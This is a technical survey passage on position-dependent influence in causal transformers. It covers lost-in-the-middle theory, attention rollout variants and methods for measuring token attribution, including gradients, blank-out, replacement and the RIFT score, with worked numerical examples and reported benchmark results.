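The paper's text gives no value for α. An appendix relates it to the strength of the value and output matrices and calls it "the fitted parameter", but doesn't report a fitted value. This is a serious gap, since the formula predicts either a large spike at the end or a near-collapse at the beginning, depending on α.

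For any α, the curve is lowest at the next-to-last token, not in the middle. The term for one attention step is flat and every other term falls as x increases, so the curve declines up to that token and then jumps at the last one.

### Tests on untrained networks

Chowdhury tested the formula on Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer language model with RoPE, using random weights and inputs of 2,048 tokens. The experiment measured how strongly a small change in each input vector affects the sum of the model's final scores for all possible next tokens. Using the sum requires only one backward pass through the network, instead of one for each token in the vocabulary.

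The measured profile had a Spearman correlation of 0.99 with the profile predicted by the formula. The Wasserstein distance between them was 0.02, so turning one into the other would require moving influence an average of 2% of the sequence length, or about 41 tokens.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems because it compares only the order of the positions, and the formula puts the first 2,047 positions in the same order for every α between 0 and 1 and every depth of at least two layers. Even the version without residual connections, which has no spike, would have almost the same correlation. The 0.99 therefore confirms that influence declines along the input in an untrained network, but gives almost no information about how steeply. The Wasserstein distance depends on α, but if Chowdhury fitted α to the same measurements, the small distance shows only that a curve with one adjustable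 number can match the profile, which is weaker than predicting it in advance.

Removing RoPE from the untrained network left the order of the positions almost unchanged, again with a correlation of 0.99. Chowdhury also found the U-shape in untrained versions of GPT-2 Small (12 layers) and GPT-2 Medium (24 layers). These models add a position vector to each token's input vector, so the argument about rotations doesn't apply to them, and the evidence is purely experimental.

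### What training changes

Chowdhury then compared the untrained Qwen2-0.5B with the trained one, averaging over 200 sequences of 2,048 tokens from Natural Questions, a dataset of questions and documents. Both profiles were high at the ends and low in the middle. The ratio of the highest point to the lowest was about 100 before training and about 1,000 after, so training did not flatten the curve.

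In the trained model, however, the rise at the end covered the final 10–15% of the tokens (some 200 to 300), whereas in the untrained model it covered only the last one. The trained model's curve also had sharp spikes elsewhere. To find out what caused them, Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents without separators, so that the subject changed at the same positions in all 200 sequences. The trained model's spikes lined up with these boundaries, while the untrained model's curve stayed smooth. The spikes are therefore a learned response to the content.

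Measuring a token's influence by its effect on the sum of all next-token scores is less suitable for a trained model. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a token can affect the sum without affecting the prediction. Chowdhury justifies using the sum by assuming that a token's position changes only the overall size of its effect, not which scores it raises or lowers. This is plausible with random weights, but training makes the model process different tokens in different ways.

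Chowdhury also trained a fresh copy of the network for 100 steps on 50 examples and measured the profile on 10 others at each step. Spikes appeared within about 50 steps, and the middle of the profile became lower relative to the last token. The training covered only about 200,000 tokens, so the experiment shows how the profile begins to change but little about how it would look after long training.

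Chowdhury argues that the U-shape persists because tokens with little influence on the output also produce a weak learning signal. The network is therefore slow to learn to use them, as if the middle had a lower learning rate. But a transformer uses the same weights at every position, so the middle has no separate weights that could learn more slowly. Training also scores a prediction at every position, so each token in the middle of a training text is the latest token for the prediction that follows it. The signal could still be weak for learning to use tokens from far back, which is the case that matters in a long prompt.

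### A random number of attention steps

Herasimchyk and colleagues place the formula in a more general model that also covers non-uniform attention. Suppose every layer has the same attention matrix A, but λ may vary between layers. In each layer, the backward walk takes an attention step with probability λ. If it takes k attention steps in total, the profile would be the last row of A^k. The predicted profile is the average of these rows, weighted by the probability of each k.

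The average number of steps is the total mixing τ. When each λ is small, the number of steps approximately follows the Poisson distribution, which describes how often an event happens when it has many chances to occur and a small probability each time. The probability of k steps is then e^(−τ) τ^k / k!, and the rollout becomes

exp[τ(A − I)] = Σ e^(−τ) (τ^k / k!) A^k

with k running from 0 upwards. The number of layers has disappeared from the calculation, and only A and τ remain. For three tokens, uniform attention and τ = 1, this gives (0.300, 0.186, 0.513), almost the same as the earlier result for 100 layers with λ = 0.01.

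The approximation is also good for 24 layers at λ = 0.05, where τ is 1.2. The exact probabilities of no step, one step and two steps are 29%, 37% and 22%, and the Poisson values are 30%, 36% and 22%. The approximation is poor at λ = 1/2, where the exact probability that the walk never moves is 6 × 10⁻⁸ and the Poisson value is e^(−12), about a hundred times larger.

Real layers have different attention matrices. To use the exponential, Herasimchyk and colleagues replace these with a single average matrix, weighting each layer by its λ. This keeps the total mixing but discards the order of the layers. The order can matter because a layer that attends locally followed by one that attends to the first token doesn't generally give the same product as the two in reverse.

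### A one-token rise and a broad rise

Herasimchyk and colleagues object that Chowdhury's formula gives a falling curve with a rise at the last token only, whereas the trained models they measured have broad profiles. In the exponential model, they prove that this shape follows whenever every position gives no more attention to later tokens than to earlier ones, as long as total mixing stays below a certain limit. For uniform attention over n tokens, that limit is

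τ < n(n − 1) ln(n/(n − 1))

or about 2,047 for an input of 2,048 tokens. A 24-layer network cannot have a total mixing above 24, so the one-token rise is certain here.

The formula doesn't account for attention that favours recent tokens. Under uniform attention, a random walk that leaves the last token is as likely to land at the beginning as next to where it started, so nothing keeps it near the end. If attention favours recent tokens, the walk can take several steps and stay close to the end, which spreads the recency effect over many positions. ALiBi produces such attention from the start. A RoPE model has to learn it, and Chowdhury found a broad rise in the trained Qwen2 but not in the untrained one, which suggests that it does.

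The objection limits what the formula can explain about trained models, but it doesn't affect the narrower claim about untrained ones. If α is small enough, tokens at both ends of an untrained network's input can influence the output more than those in the middle. The rise at the end then comes from the residual connection and is confined to the last token.

For other attention matrices, Herasimchyk and colleagues give conditions that do guarantee higher ends within the exponential model. One of them uses only the attention that the final position gives to itself and to the first token. Let b be the share it gives to all other positions, and η the fraction of b that goes directly to the first token. If η is above 1/(n − 1), the profile has endpoint elevation whenever

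0 < τ < (1/b) ln((n − 1 − η)/(1 − η))

The first token receives enough influence directly, and the limit on τ ensures that the last token keeps enough of its own influence. For example, if the final position of a 256-token input gives 2% of its attention to itself and 20% to the first token, any total mixing below about 5.9 is enough. Under uniform attention, η is exactly 1/(n − 1), so the condition just fails, but the ends of the profile can still be higher because of indirect routes.

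A second test, for a block U-shape with a given division of the input into beginning, middle and end, accounts for indirect routes. It calculates how likely the walk is to be in each block after each number of steps up to some K. Walks that take more than K steps can't leave the beginning once they have reached it, so the share of them that ends there has a known minimum. If the minimum shares at the beginning and end both exceed the most that could remain in the middle, the profile is U-shaped for that division. Whenever such a U-shape exists, the test confirms it for a large enough K. The test requires A and τ, but no measurement of influence.

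### Treating depth as continuous time

The exponential is also the limit reached when a network's total mixing is divided among more and more layers. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (Huan and Yuan, 2026) starts from this limit. It treats depth as time and describes the states by a differential equation in which each layer is a small time step. Its model is more complete than rollout because it includes the feed-forward block, normalisation of the states and the effect of a token on the attention weights, but it yields no general formula for the profile.

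They also define influence differently, as the squared size of the gradient of the loss (the prediction error) with respect to each position's input, averaged over the data and rescaled to a density. Because of the squaring, a gradient three times as large counts nine times as much.

Huan and Yuan split the gradient at each input position into three parts. The first, the residual part, is the gradient at the same position after the last layer, carried back unchanged. The second comes from later positions through attention. Early positions can receive more of it because more positions come after them, which makes primacy possible. The third covers effects that stay at one position, such as those of the feed-forward block.

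The analysis of recency shows that reading only the last row of rollout assumes that only the prediction after the final token matters. When the loss depends only on that prediction, the gradient after the last layer is concentrated at the final position, and the residual connection carries this concentration back to the input. In ordinary training, the loss averages over predictions at all positions, so the residual connection gives the end no particular advantage. Recency therefore also depends on where the output is read, because the residual connection preserves a bias towards the end but doesn't create one.

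Huan and Yuan use small counterexamples to show that neither the mask nor the residual connection forces a U-shape. If the value matrices are zero, the causal mask is still present but attention carries nothing, so an even loss gives a flat profile. The parts of the gradient can also cancel. Suppose the residual part is (1, 1/2, 1) at the beginning, middle and end, and the part from attention is (−1, 1/2, −1). Squaring each part separately gives (1, 1/4, 1), a U-shape. Their sum is (0, 1, 0), which puts all the influence in the middle. Rollout can't produce this result because it adds only non-negative shares.

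The profile is provably U-shaped if the attention part at the beginning and the residual part at the end are both large enough to outweigh everything in the middle, even after the worst cancellation that correlations between the parts allow. Checking this condition requires the network's gradients, so it is more useful for explaining a profile than for predicting one.

The framework also gives an exact equation for how the profile changes during training. A position's share grows when its squared gradient shrinks more slowly than the average over all positions. The equation alone doesn't settle Chowdhury's claim that the initial U-shape persists, because the rates of change depend on the data and the network's current weights.

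Huan and Yuan tested their framework only in small simulations and did not compare a predicted profile with the measured influence in a trained language model. According to Herasimchyk and colleagues, the simulations used 48 positions, states of four numbers and fixed uniform attention. With states of a single number, the simulated network reduces to exp[τ(A − I)] after rescaling. Chowdhury's formula approaches the same limit as depth grows and α shrinks in inverse proportion.

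## Measuring the influence of each position

Researchers can measure a token's influence by shifting its input vector slightly, blanking it out, or replacing it with another token. They also have to choose which output to record. Different choices can give different influence profiles for the same model, so how well a theory fits depends partly on how they measure influence.

### Small changes to the input vector

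Herasimchyk and colleagues use gradient influence as their main measure. For each prompt, they take the token y that the model considers most probable and calculate

g_j = ‖∇P(y)‖

where P(y) is the probability of y and the gradient ∇ is taken with respect to the input vector at position j. The gradient lists how fast P(y) changes with each number in that vector, and its length g_j is the fastest rate of change in any direction. If g_j is 0.05, shifting the vector by a distance of 0.01 changes the probability by at most about 0.0005.

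This measure takes little compute because one backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all positions. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) timed a backward pass at 0.027 seconds on a single graphics card, compared with 0.069 seconds for the forward pass that makes the prediction.

Chowdhury defines a position's influence as its effect on the whole final state instead of on one probability. The Jacobian J_j is a table of how fast each number in the final state changes with each number in the input vector at position j. Its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, measures the overall effect. Calculating the norm exactly takes one backward pass for each number in the final state, or 896 passes for Qwen2-0.5B.

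A projection needs much less computation than the full norm. Researchers choose a direction v in the space of final states and measure only the change along it, ‖vᵀJ_j‖, which takes one backward pass. Chowdhury's sum of all next-token scores is one such projection. If the entries of v are +1 or −1 at random, the squared length of vᵀJ_j equals the squared norm of the Jacobian on average, so a few random projections can estimate the full norm. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello, 2026) uses an estimator of this type.

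Liu and colleagues propose three projections. The first follows the score of a chosen next token. The second follows the length of the final state, which controls how confident the prediction is. The third follows the direction in which the probabilities of all next tokens change fastest. The full norm counts every change in the final state equally, even one that doesn't change the prediction.

To test these measures, Liu and colleagues set the vectors of the top-ranked 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens to zero and recorded how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. They used six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, on passages with a missing last word and on translations from German. For Llama 3.2 1B on the missing-word task, the combined score was 0.26 for randomly chosen tokens, 1.30 for the projection onto the correct token's score, and 1.32 for each of the other two projections.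 The projections differed far less from one another here than from random choice. The test shows whether a measure finds the most important tokens, but not whether it gives every position the right share.

### Saturation

A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing a token. Suppose a token adds 10 to the predicted word's logit (its score before softmax), bringing it to 7, and the alternatives together amount to one rival with a logit of 0. The predicted word then has a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−7)), or about 0.999.

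The gradient of this probability with respect to the logit is p(1 − p), which is only 0.0009. By linear extrapolation, removing the token should lower the probability by 0.009. Removing it actually lowers the logit to −3 and the probability to 0.047, a drop about 100 times as large as predicted. The gradient underestimates the effect because of saturation, which means the probability is so close to 1 that small changes in the logit hardly affect it.

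Within a single prompt, every position's gradient contains the same factor, p(1 − p), where p is the output probability. The factor cancels when we convert the gradients into shares, so saturation doesn't distort the prompt's gradient profile. It does affect averages of raw gradients over several prompts. The factor is about 0.001 at a probability of 0.999 and 0.25 at 0.5, so if two prompts with these probabilities are otherwise equally sensitive, the uncertain one counts about 250 times as much in the average.

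For example, suppose the confident prompt has the profile (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and the uncertain one (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). Herasimchyk and colleagues average the raw gradients and then convert them into shares, which here gives about (0.10, 0.10, 0.80), a profile with recency but no primacy. Converting each prompt's gradients into shares before averaging gives (0.45, 0.10, 0.45), a U-shape. Both methods are defensible. The first measures total sensitivity across the corpus, so its profile mostly describes prompts where the model's prediction was uncertain, while the second gives each prompt equal weight.

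Saturation inside the network doesn't cancel in this way. If a head already gives a token nearly all of its attention, a small change in the attention scores barely alters the token's weight, though a large change could shift the head's attention entirely to other tokens.

A related measure, gradient × input, multiplies the gradient by the input vector itself, which gives a straight-line estimate of the effect of setting the vector to zero. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, showed why this estimate can fail in transformers, using models that classify inputs rather than generate text. Transformers repeatedly normalise their states to a standard size, so making a state slightly longer or shorter has almost no effect on what follows. As a result, the gradient × input scores before a normalisation step add up to only

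ε/(ε + variance)

of their sum after it, where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The gradient's length avoids this particular problem because it considers changes in every direction.

Ali and colleagues got better explanations by holding the attention weights and the normalisation factors fixed during the backward pass. Rollout also holds the attention weights fixed, so testing it against a measure corrected this way would build one of rollout's own assumptions into the test.

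Integrated gradients deal with saturation by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a blank vector to the real one. In the example, the average slope between logits of −3 and 7 is 0.095, and multiplying it by the difference of 10 gives the true drop of 0.952. *GrAInS* (2025) found this the most reliable of the gradient methods it tried. Liu and colleagues, using 20 points along the path, found a clear advantage only for Gemma-3 4B on translation. For Llama 3.2 3B, integrated gradients did worse than gradient × input on both tasks. Each point on the path needs its own backward pass, and most points are vectors that don't correspond to any real token.

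### Setting a vector to zero

Blank-out measures the effect of a large change directly. Herasimchyk and colleagues set the input vector at position j to zero, leave all other vectors and positions as they were, and calculate

b_j = |z_y(x) − z_y(x without j)|

where z_y is the logit of the token that the model originally predicted. In the saturation example, the influential token gets its full value of 10. The drawback is cost, because every position needs its own forward pass. A prompt of 256 tokens takes 257 passes, including one for the original, and 1,000 such prompts take 257,000.

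The model has also had no chance to learn what to do with a zero vector, because ordinary tokens don't have one. Zeroing the vector doesn't remove the position either. In a first attention layer without bias terms, a zero vector produces a key of zeros, so its score with every query is 0. If the other tokens' scores are around −2, the blank position receives about seven times as much attention as each of them (before any distance penalty), but its value vector is zero, so it contributes nothing to that layer's output. After the first layer, the position's state contains only what that layer has added, and the next normalisation step scales this up to the standard size.

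Part of the change in the output may therefore come from the input being abnormal rather than from the loss of the token. This is a particular concern at the first position, which often acts as an attention sink. Gradients have a similar problem. Liu and colleagues found raised gradient influence for the earliest tokens in a random series of numbers, and attributed it to attention sinks.

### Replacing a token with a similar one

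Replacing a token with another of the same kind keeps the input closer to what the model encountered in training, because the altered prompt still consists of real tokens in a familiar format. In *RIFT*, Jin, Dong and Li (2026) used prompts containing records such as "river: M" and asked the model for the letter that belongs to a given word. They replaced letters with unused letters, key words with unused key words, and filler words with other filler words.

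They replaced each token with a random one, twice, and recorded how much the difference between two logits changed, one for the correct letter and one for a letter that never appears as a value in the prompt. Using the difference cancels out any shift that affects both logits equally. They then averaged the absolute changes from the two replacements. In a second test, on questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, they replaced words with random words of the same capitalisation and recorded the change in the log-probability of the answer.

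Replacing a token measures its effect relative to the substitute's, so the result depends on the substitute. A close synonym could leave the prediction unchanged even if the original word was essential, while a misleading substitute could add its own influence. Random words can also make a sentence ungrammatical. Using several substitutes reduces the dependence on any one of them, but each requires another forward pass. With one replacement per token, measuring a full Wikipedia prompt took 4.4 seconds for Qwen3-1.7B and 11.4 seconds for Llama 3.2 3B on a single graphics card, without running prompts in parallel.

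### How the output and the prompts affect the profile

For large changes, the choice between logit and probability affects even a single prompt's profile. Suppose the prompt in the saturation example has a second token that adds 4 to the logit. Removing each token separately gives these results.

| Recorded output | Change without the first token | Change without the second token | First token's share |
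|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Probability | 0.952 | 0.047 | 95% |
| Log-probability | 3.05 | 0.048 | 98% |

The second token has 29% of the influence when measured by the logit and only 5% when measured by the probability, because the model still makes the same prediction without it. But a single logit, like Chowdhury's sum, can change while the prediction stays the same.

Researchers also have to choose between signed and absolute changes. If the token at some position raises the logit by 2 in half of the prompts and lowers it by 2 in the rest, the position's average signed change is zero, even though its token matters in every prompt. An influence profile has no negative entries, so it needs absolute changes. But small incidental changes then add up instead of cancelling. Suppose blanking any of 10 important tokens in a 256-token prompt changes the logit by 2, and blanking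 any other token changes it by 0.4. The 10 important tokens then get only 17% of the measured influence, and the profile looks much flatter than it should.

The measured influence also depends on the text used. Herasimchyk and colleagues measured gradient influence on FineWeb-Edu, Wikipedia and DCLM-Baseline, a second collection of web text. They discarded documents shorter than 256 tokens and cut the rest to that length, so all their prompts start at the beginning of a document and most stop partway through.

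We can estimate how far the profile moves between these collections from Herasimchyk and colleagues' results for attention-only rollout, which sets λ = 1 in every layer. Attention-only rollout puts almost all the influence on the first token, so the Wasserstein distance between its prediction and a measured profile is roughly the average distance of the measured influence from the start of the prompt. In all ten language models they tested, five with ALiBi and five with RoPE, this distance is greater on Wikipedia than on DCLM-Baseline, by 0.02 to 0.08. The average difference is 0.06, or about 15 tokens in a prompt of 256.

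Prompt length has a similar effect. For the five models with RoPE, the average position of influence by the same estimate is 62–65% of the way through a 256-token Wikipedia prompt and 67–76% of the way through a 2,048-token one. A measured profile is therefore specific to a model, a prompt length and a kind of text.

### How far the measures agree

Herasimchyk and colleagues compared gradient and blank-out profiles for the same ten models on FineWeb-Edu. The Wasserstein distance between the two ranged from 0.03 to 0.10 and averaged 0.06, about as large as the average shift between Wikipedia and DCLM-Baseline.

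The disagreement is mostly in one direction. In eight of the ten models, blank-out places influence nearer the end of the prompt than the gradient does, judging again by the distance from attention-only rollout. The comparison doesn't show why, because the two measures differ in both the size of the change and the recorded output. The gradient uses the probability and blank-out uses the logit, so they also weight confident and uncertain prompts differently.

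These figures help judge how well a theory fits. A prediction 0.05 away from the gradient profile is about as close as another reasonable measure would be, so reducing the distance further wouldn't clearly make the theory more accurate. A distance of 0.6 is far too large for the choice of measure to explain. The average disagreement is not a strict limit, because a prediction can be closer to one measure than the two measures are to each other. But if it is very close to one, it can't be as close to the other. For Falcon 7B, the measures are 0.10 apart, so a prediction that is 0.03 from the gradient profile must be at least 0.07 from the blank-out profile. Close agreement between the measures would not prove them right, since they could share an error.

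Measurements on single prompts are noisier. Jin and colleagues ranked 12 tokens per prompt by the effect of replacing them, with a separate ranking for each of the two random replacements. Across nine sets of prompts, the average Spearman correlation between the two rankings was only 0.59 to 0.71. In the lookup prompts, it fell to 0.29 to 0.43 for tokens outside the relevant records, whose effects were small. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) reports a similar problem when comparing integrated gradients with the effects of editing tokens. The correlation was lower when the comparison included every token, probably because most tokens had low scores and noise mostly determined their order.

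A prediction can correlate with one replacement's ranking more strongly than two replacements agree with each other, because both rankings contain noise. If this noise is independent and equally large, a perfect prediction would correlate with a single replacement at about the square root of their agreement, or 0.77 to 0.84. Averaging the two replacements raises this to between 0.86 and 0.91, according to Jin and colleagues, who treat the range as a rough guide because the formula wasn't designed for rankings. A correlation of 0.65 with the averaged effects would therefore be substantial but leave room for improvement.

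Different kinds of measure can agree with each other much less than two replacements do. On the lookup prompts, gradient × input had a correlation of 0.18 to 0.33 with the replacement effects. Noise in the replacements can't be the main reason for correlations this low, so a straight-line estimate such as this can be a poor guide to what happens when a token changes.

Researchers haven't settled which measure is best for language models. *GrAInS* favours integrated gradients, but *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports that integrated gradients often score low or even negative, while its own method scores highest for every model and task. The tests also differ. Some check whether removing the top-ranked tokens damages the prediction, a result that depends only on how the tokens are ranked. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) instead compares the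 size of each predicted change with the size of the actual change. This is closer to what an influence profile needs, because the profile's shares depend on the size of each token's influence as well as the ranking.

Tokens that strongly influence one model tend to influence others too. Maiorca and colleagues measured the gradient of the log-probability of the actual next token in 16 models from six families. On the same text, each model's ranking of the tokens had an average correlation of 0.77 with the consensus of the others. However, they summed influence over all output positions, not just the last, and removed the average effect of position before comparing models. The correlation therefore measures agreement about which words matter in a text, not whether the models share a position profile.

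## Predicting influence within a single prompt

A theory can fit the average profile without identifying the tokens that mattered in any one prompt. Rollout could in principle do both, because researchers can calculate it from a single prompt's attention weights. They test whether it identifies the tokens that mattered by comparing its ranking of the prompt's tokens with the measured effect of changing each one.

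### The first comparison, without a causal mask

Abnar and Zuidema made this comparison in 2020 on 2,000 sentences that stop just before a verb. Alongside rollout, they tested attention flow, which treats the mixing weights as capacities and scores a token by the largest amount that could flow from it to the output. Rollout multiplies the weights along a route, while attention flow limits each route to the smallest capacity among its links. Routes that share a link must split its capacity.

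The table gives the average Spearman correlation with blank-out influence. The attention weights come from one layer at a time, while rollout and attention flow combine that layer with all earlier ones.

| Layer | Attention weights | Rollout | Attention flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 4 | −0.09 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
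| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The first layer's weights alone did almost as well as the full rollout. The results for rollout and attention flow also depended on the measure and the task. When gradients replaced blank-out as the measure, rollout's correlation fell to 0.54 and attention flow's to 0.61. On DistilBERT, a pretrained network adapted to judge whether a film review is positive, neither method's correlation with gradients exceeded 0.14.

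None of these networks had a causal mask, so we can't tell from the 2020 results how well either method ranks tokens in a language model.

### Following one route instead of all of them

Jin and colleagues compared both methods' scores with the effects of replacing tokens in language models, and proposed their own score, RIFT. They represent the network as a grid with one point for each position after each layer. A link runs from position j to position i in the next layer if i can attend to j. Its conductance is entry (i, j) of the mixing matrix with λ = 1/2, which fixed rollout also uses. Its resistance is 1 divided by the conductance.

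The resistance of a route is the sum of the resistances of its links. For each token, Jin and colleagues find the lowest-resistance route to the final position, and the token's RIFT score is 1 divided by that route's resistance.

A short algorithm finds the lowest-resistance routes for all tokens in one pass, working backward from the last layer. For each position in a layer, it adds the resistance of each outgoing link to the lowest resistance already found from the position the link leads to, and keeps the smallest total. In the earlier example with three tokens, two layers and uniform attention, the links into the final position have resistances of 6, 6 and 1.5. For the first token, staying in place in the first layer and moving to the final position in the second has a total resistance of 1 + 6 = 7. Going through the second position gives 4 + 6 = 10, and moving to the final position in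 the first layer and staying there gives 6 + 1.5 = 7.5. The lowest total is 7, so the first token's score is 1/7. The number of operations grows with the number of layers times the square of the prompt length.

Adding resistances penalises a weak link more than multiplying weights does. A route with link weights of 0.1 and 0.1 has the same product (0.01) as a route with weights of 0.01 and 1, but its total resistance is 20 rather than 101.

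Staying at the same position has a resistance of between 1 and 2 per layer, because the residual connection alone gives a conductance of 1/2. A jump to another position has a resistance of 2 divided by the attention weight, which is 10 for a weight of 0.2 and 200 for a weight of 0.01. The score therefore depends mainly on whether the final position attends strongly to the token in at least one layer, either directly or through a chain of equally strong attention links.

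Effective resistance uses the same grid but lets the current spread over all routes at once, as it would in a real circuit with several wires in parallel. Its score is the effective conductance, 1 divided by that resistance. The four methods give these scores in the three-token example:

| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.319 | 0.236 | 0.444 |
| Attention flow | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
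| Effective conductance | 0.376 | 0.270 | 0.333 |
| RIFT | 0.143 | 0.136 | 0.333 |

Only rollout produces shares that sum to 1, so for the other methods only the ranking of tokens matters. Effective conductance ranks the first token above the last even with only two layers.

### Why adding up routes favours early tokens

Jin and colleagues isolate the effect of position by giving every link the same conductance c. Consider a token at distance d from the final position in a network with L layers, where L is at least 2. They prove four results:

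- The RIFT score is c/L at every distance.
- Attention flow is c(d + 1).
- Effective conductance is between c(d + 1)/L and c(d + 1), and never falls as d grows.
- Rollout is c^L times the number of routes, which for large d grows like d^(L−1).

When all the links are identical, attention flow gives a token 100 positions back about 50 times the score of the token just before the final position. RIFT gives both tokens the same score.

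The proof for attention flow starts from the links that leave the token in the first layer. Only d + 1 of them can lead to the final position, so the flow can't exceed c(d + 1). The flow reaches this limit when one stream follows each of these links, stays at its new position through the middle layers, and moves to the final position in the last layer. These d + 1 routes share no links, so each can carry the full c.

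The same routes give the lower bound for effective conductance. Each has resistance L/c, so d + 1 of them in parallel have resistance L/(c(d + 1)). The first-layer links again give the upper bound. Current from a token one position earlier can reach all the same places after the first layer, so moving to an earlier token never lowers the score.

Real attention can't have equal conductances, because the weights in each row sum to 1 and later rows have more entries. To test the effect of assuming they are equal, Jin and colleagues built a second version of the grid for two Qwen3 models. They used gradients to measure how strongly each layer's output at one position responds to its input at another, and used these measurements as the conductances. Setting all of them to the same constant left the ranking by effective resistance almost unchanged, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.98.

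Another problem with attention flow is that it can rank tokens by position alone. All flow into the final position arrives over the last layer's links, and flow from a given token can use only the links from that token's position or later ones. The flow is therefore at most the sum of the last layer's mixing weights from that position to the end. In the instruction-tuned Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, it equaled this sum. Because all the weights are positive, the sum is larger for earlier tokens, so attention flow ranked the tokens from earliest to latest regardless of the text.

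### Correcting attention flow for position

Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, had already tried to remove the effect of position. They required that if all links have the same capacity c, every token should have a score of c. To achieve this, they divide the flow from token m towards the prediction of token n by

1 + (N − (n − m)) − m

where N is the total number of tokens. But m cancels, leaving 1 + N − n, which is the same for every source token. As printed, the correction rescales all the scores in a prompt equally and can't change their order. By the equal-conductance result, the divisor should be n − m. The formula may be a misprint that their software doesn't share.

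Their examples still show a strong position effect. In GPT-2 and the conversational model DialogPT, the first token had the largest flow regardless of the input. Metzger and colleagues suggested that this might help DialogPT because it was trained on Reddit conversations, which contain many very short sentences. A simpler explanation, which also covers GPT-2, is that the first token has so many routes to the output. They illustrated the method with individual prompts, such as one where the flow from "profession" rose sharply when GPT-2 predicted "doctor". They did not compare the flow scores with the effects of changing tokens.

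Dividing by the correct number could also overcorrect, replacing a preference for early tokens with a preference for late ones. Suppose the flow equals the sum of the last layer's weights from the token to the end, as in the Qwen3 model. This sum always includes the final position's weight on itself, which is at least 1/2, and it never exceeds 1. For the tenth-to-last token, dividing by 10 would give a score of at least 0.05. For the hundredth-to-last token, dividing by 100 would give at most 0.01.

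### A test with the rule fixed in advance

Jin and colleagues originally expected effective resistance to predict influence. On 192 exploratory prompts for each of two models, its correlations with the replacement effects were −0.14 and −0.01, while RIFT reached 0.59 and 0.62. Because they chose RIFT after seeing these results, they needed new prompts for a fair test. Before measuring influence on those prompts, they finalized the code, the sample sizes and a success rule. RIFT had to beat rollout, attention flow and token distance (which ranks tokens by how close they are to the end) in every set of prompts, each time with a 95% confidence interval above zero.

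The test used 576 prompts, in nine sets of 64. The models were three versions of Qwen3 with 1.7 or 4 billion parameters and a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion. In 448 of the prompts, the task was to retrieve a letter. Some of these used the simple lookup described earlier, some required two steps, from one word to another and then to a letter, and some listed two conflicting letters for the same word and asked for the first. The other 128 prompts were questions with one-word answers about Wikipedia paragraphs, taken from SQuAD, a standard question-answering dataset.

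They scored 12 tokens in each prompt, including the ones that led to the answer, some from other records or sentences, and some filler. For each score, the table gives its correlation with the average effect of two replacements, calculated within each prompt and then averaged across prompts.

| Task | Prompts | RIFT | Rollout | Token distance | Attention flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step lookup | 283 | 0.55 | 0.23 | −0.11 | 0.08 |
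| Two-step lookup | 34 | 0.68 | −0.03 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| First of two values | 131 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| Wikipedia questions | 128 | 0.68 | 0.32 | −0.15 | 0.14 |

RIFT met the rule in all 27 comparisons. Its correlations for the nine sets ranged from 0.52 to 0.68, and its lead over the three baselines ranged from 0.23 to 0.88. Rollout's correlations, calculated by subtracting RIFT's lead over rollout from RIFT's correlations, ranged from about 0.03 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 to 0.37 for Llama on Wikipedia questions. Token distance did well only on two-step lookup, where the relevant records always came just before the question.

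RIFT's scores correlated with the effects of replacing each token once 77–96% as strongly as the effects of a second replacement did. On the Wikipedia questions, RIFT scored a whole prompt in 1.3 milliseconds on one processor thread once the attention weights were available, while replacing every token took several seconds. Rollout took 0.1 milliseconds, and attention flow and effective resistance took about a minute each.

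The choice of tokens helps explain the high correlations. The 12 tokens include many more relevant tokens than a random sample would, and much of the correlation comes from separating these from the rest. In the retrieval tasks, scoring tokens only by whether they belong to a relevant record would give a correlation of 0.65 to 0.70, higher than RIFT's. Among the other tokens, RIFT's correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33, although these tokens' effects were small and noisy.

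It did better on the Wikipedia questions, where it beat simply marking the answer and the question words around it, which reached a correlation of about 0.6. Among the remaining words, it had a correlation of 0.44 for Qwen3 and 0.42 for Llama. It ranked the answer word first in 115 of the 128 prompts (64 per model), while no baseline did so in more than 13 of the 64 for either model.

The prompts had at most 307 tokens, and all answers were one token long. On SQuAD, Jin and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly. The results may not hold for long documents, larger models or answers of several sentences.

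### Where rollout goes wrong

Rollout mostly ranked earlier tokens higher. Its ranking's correlation with closeness to the end of the prompt was between −0.91 and −0.54 in the nine sets, where −1 means the tokens are ranked exactly from earliest to latest. Effective resistance followed position more closely, with correlations of −0.96 to −0.89. Attention flow's correlation was −1 in 383 of the 384 Qwen3 prompts, but only −0.67 to −0.55 in Llama.

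Rollout's preference for early tokens builds up with depth. When Jin and colleagues used only the first two layers of the smaller Qwen3 models, rollout favoured late tokens, and its scores had a correlation of 0.59 with token position. With all 28 layers, it favoured early tokens, and the correlation was −0.66. This is the drift towards primacy that Herasimchyk and colleagues describe. RIFT's correlation with position was 0.14 at full depth.

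Jin and colleagues also scored each token by the route with the largest product of weights, which is the largest term in rollout's sum. This score trailed RIFT by only 0.01 to 0.10, whereas rollout trailed RIFT by 0.23 to 0.50. Rollout and the largest-route score use the same attention weights and λ, so most of rollout's error comes from adding the other routes.

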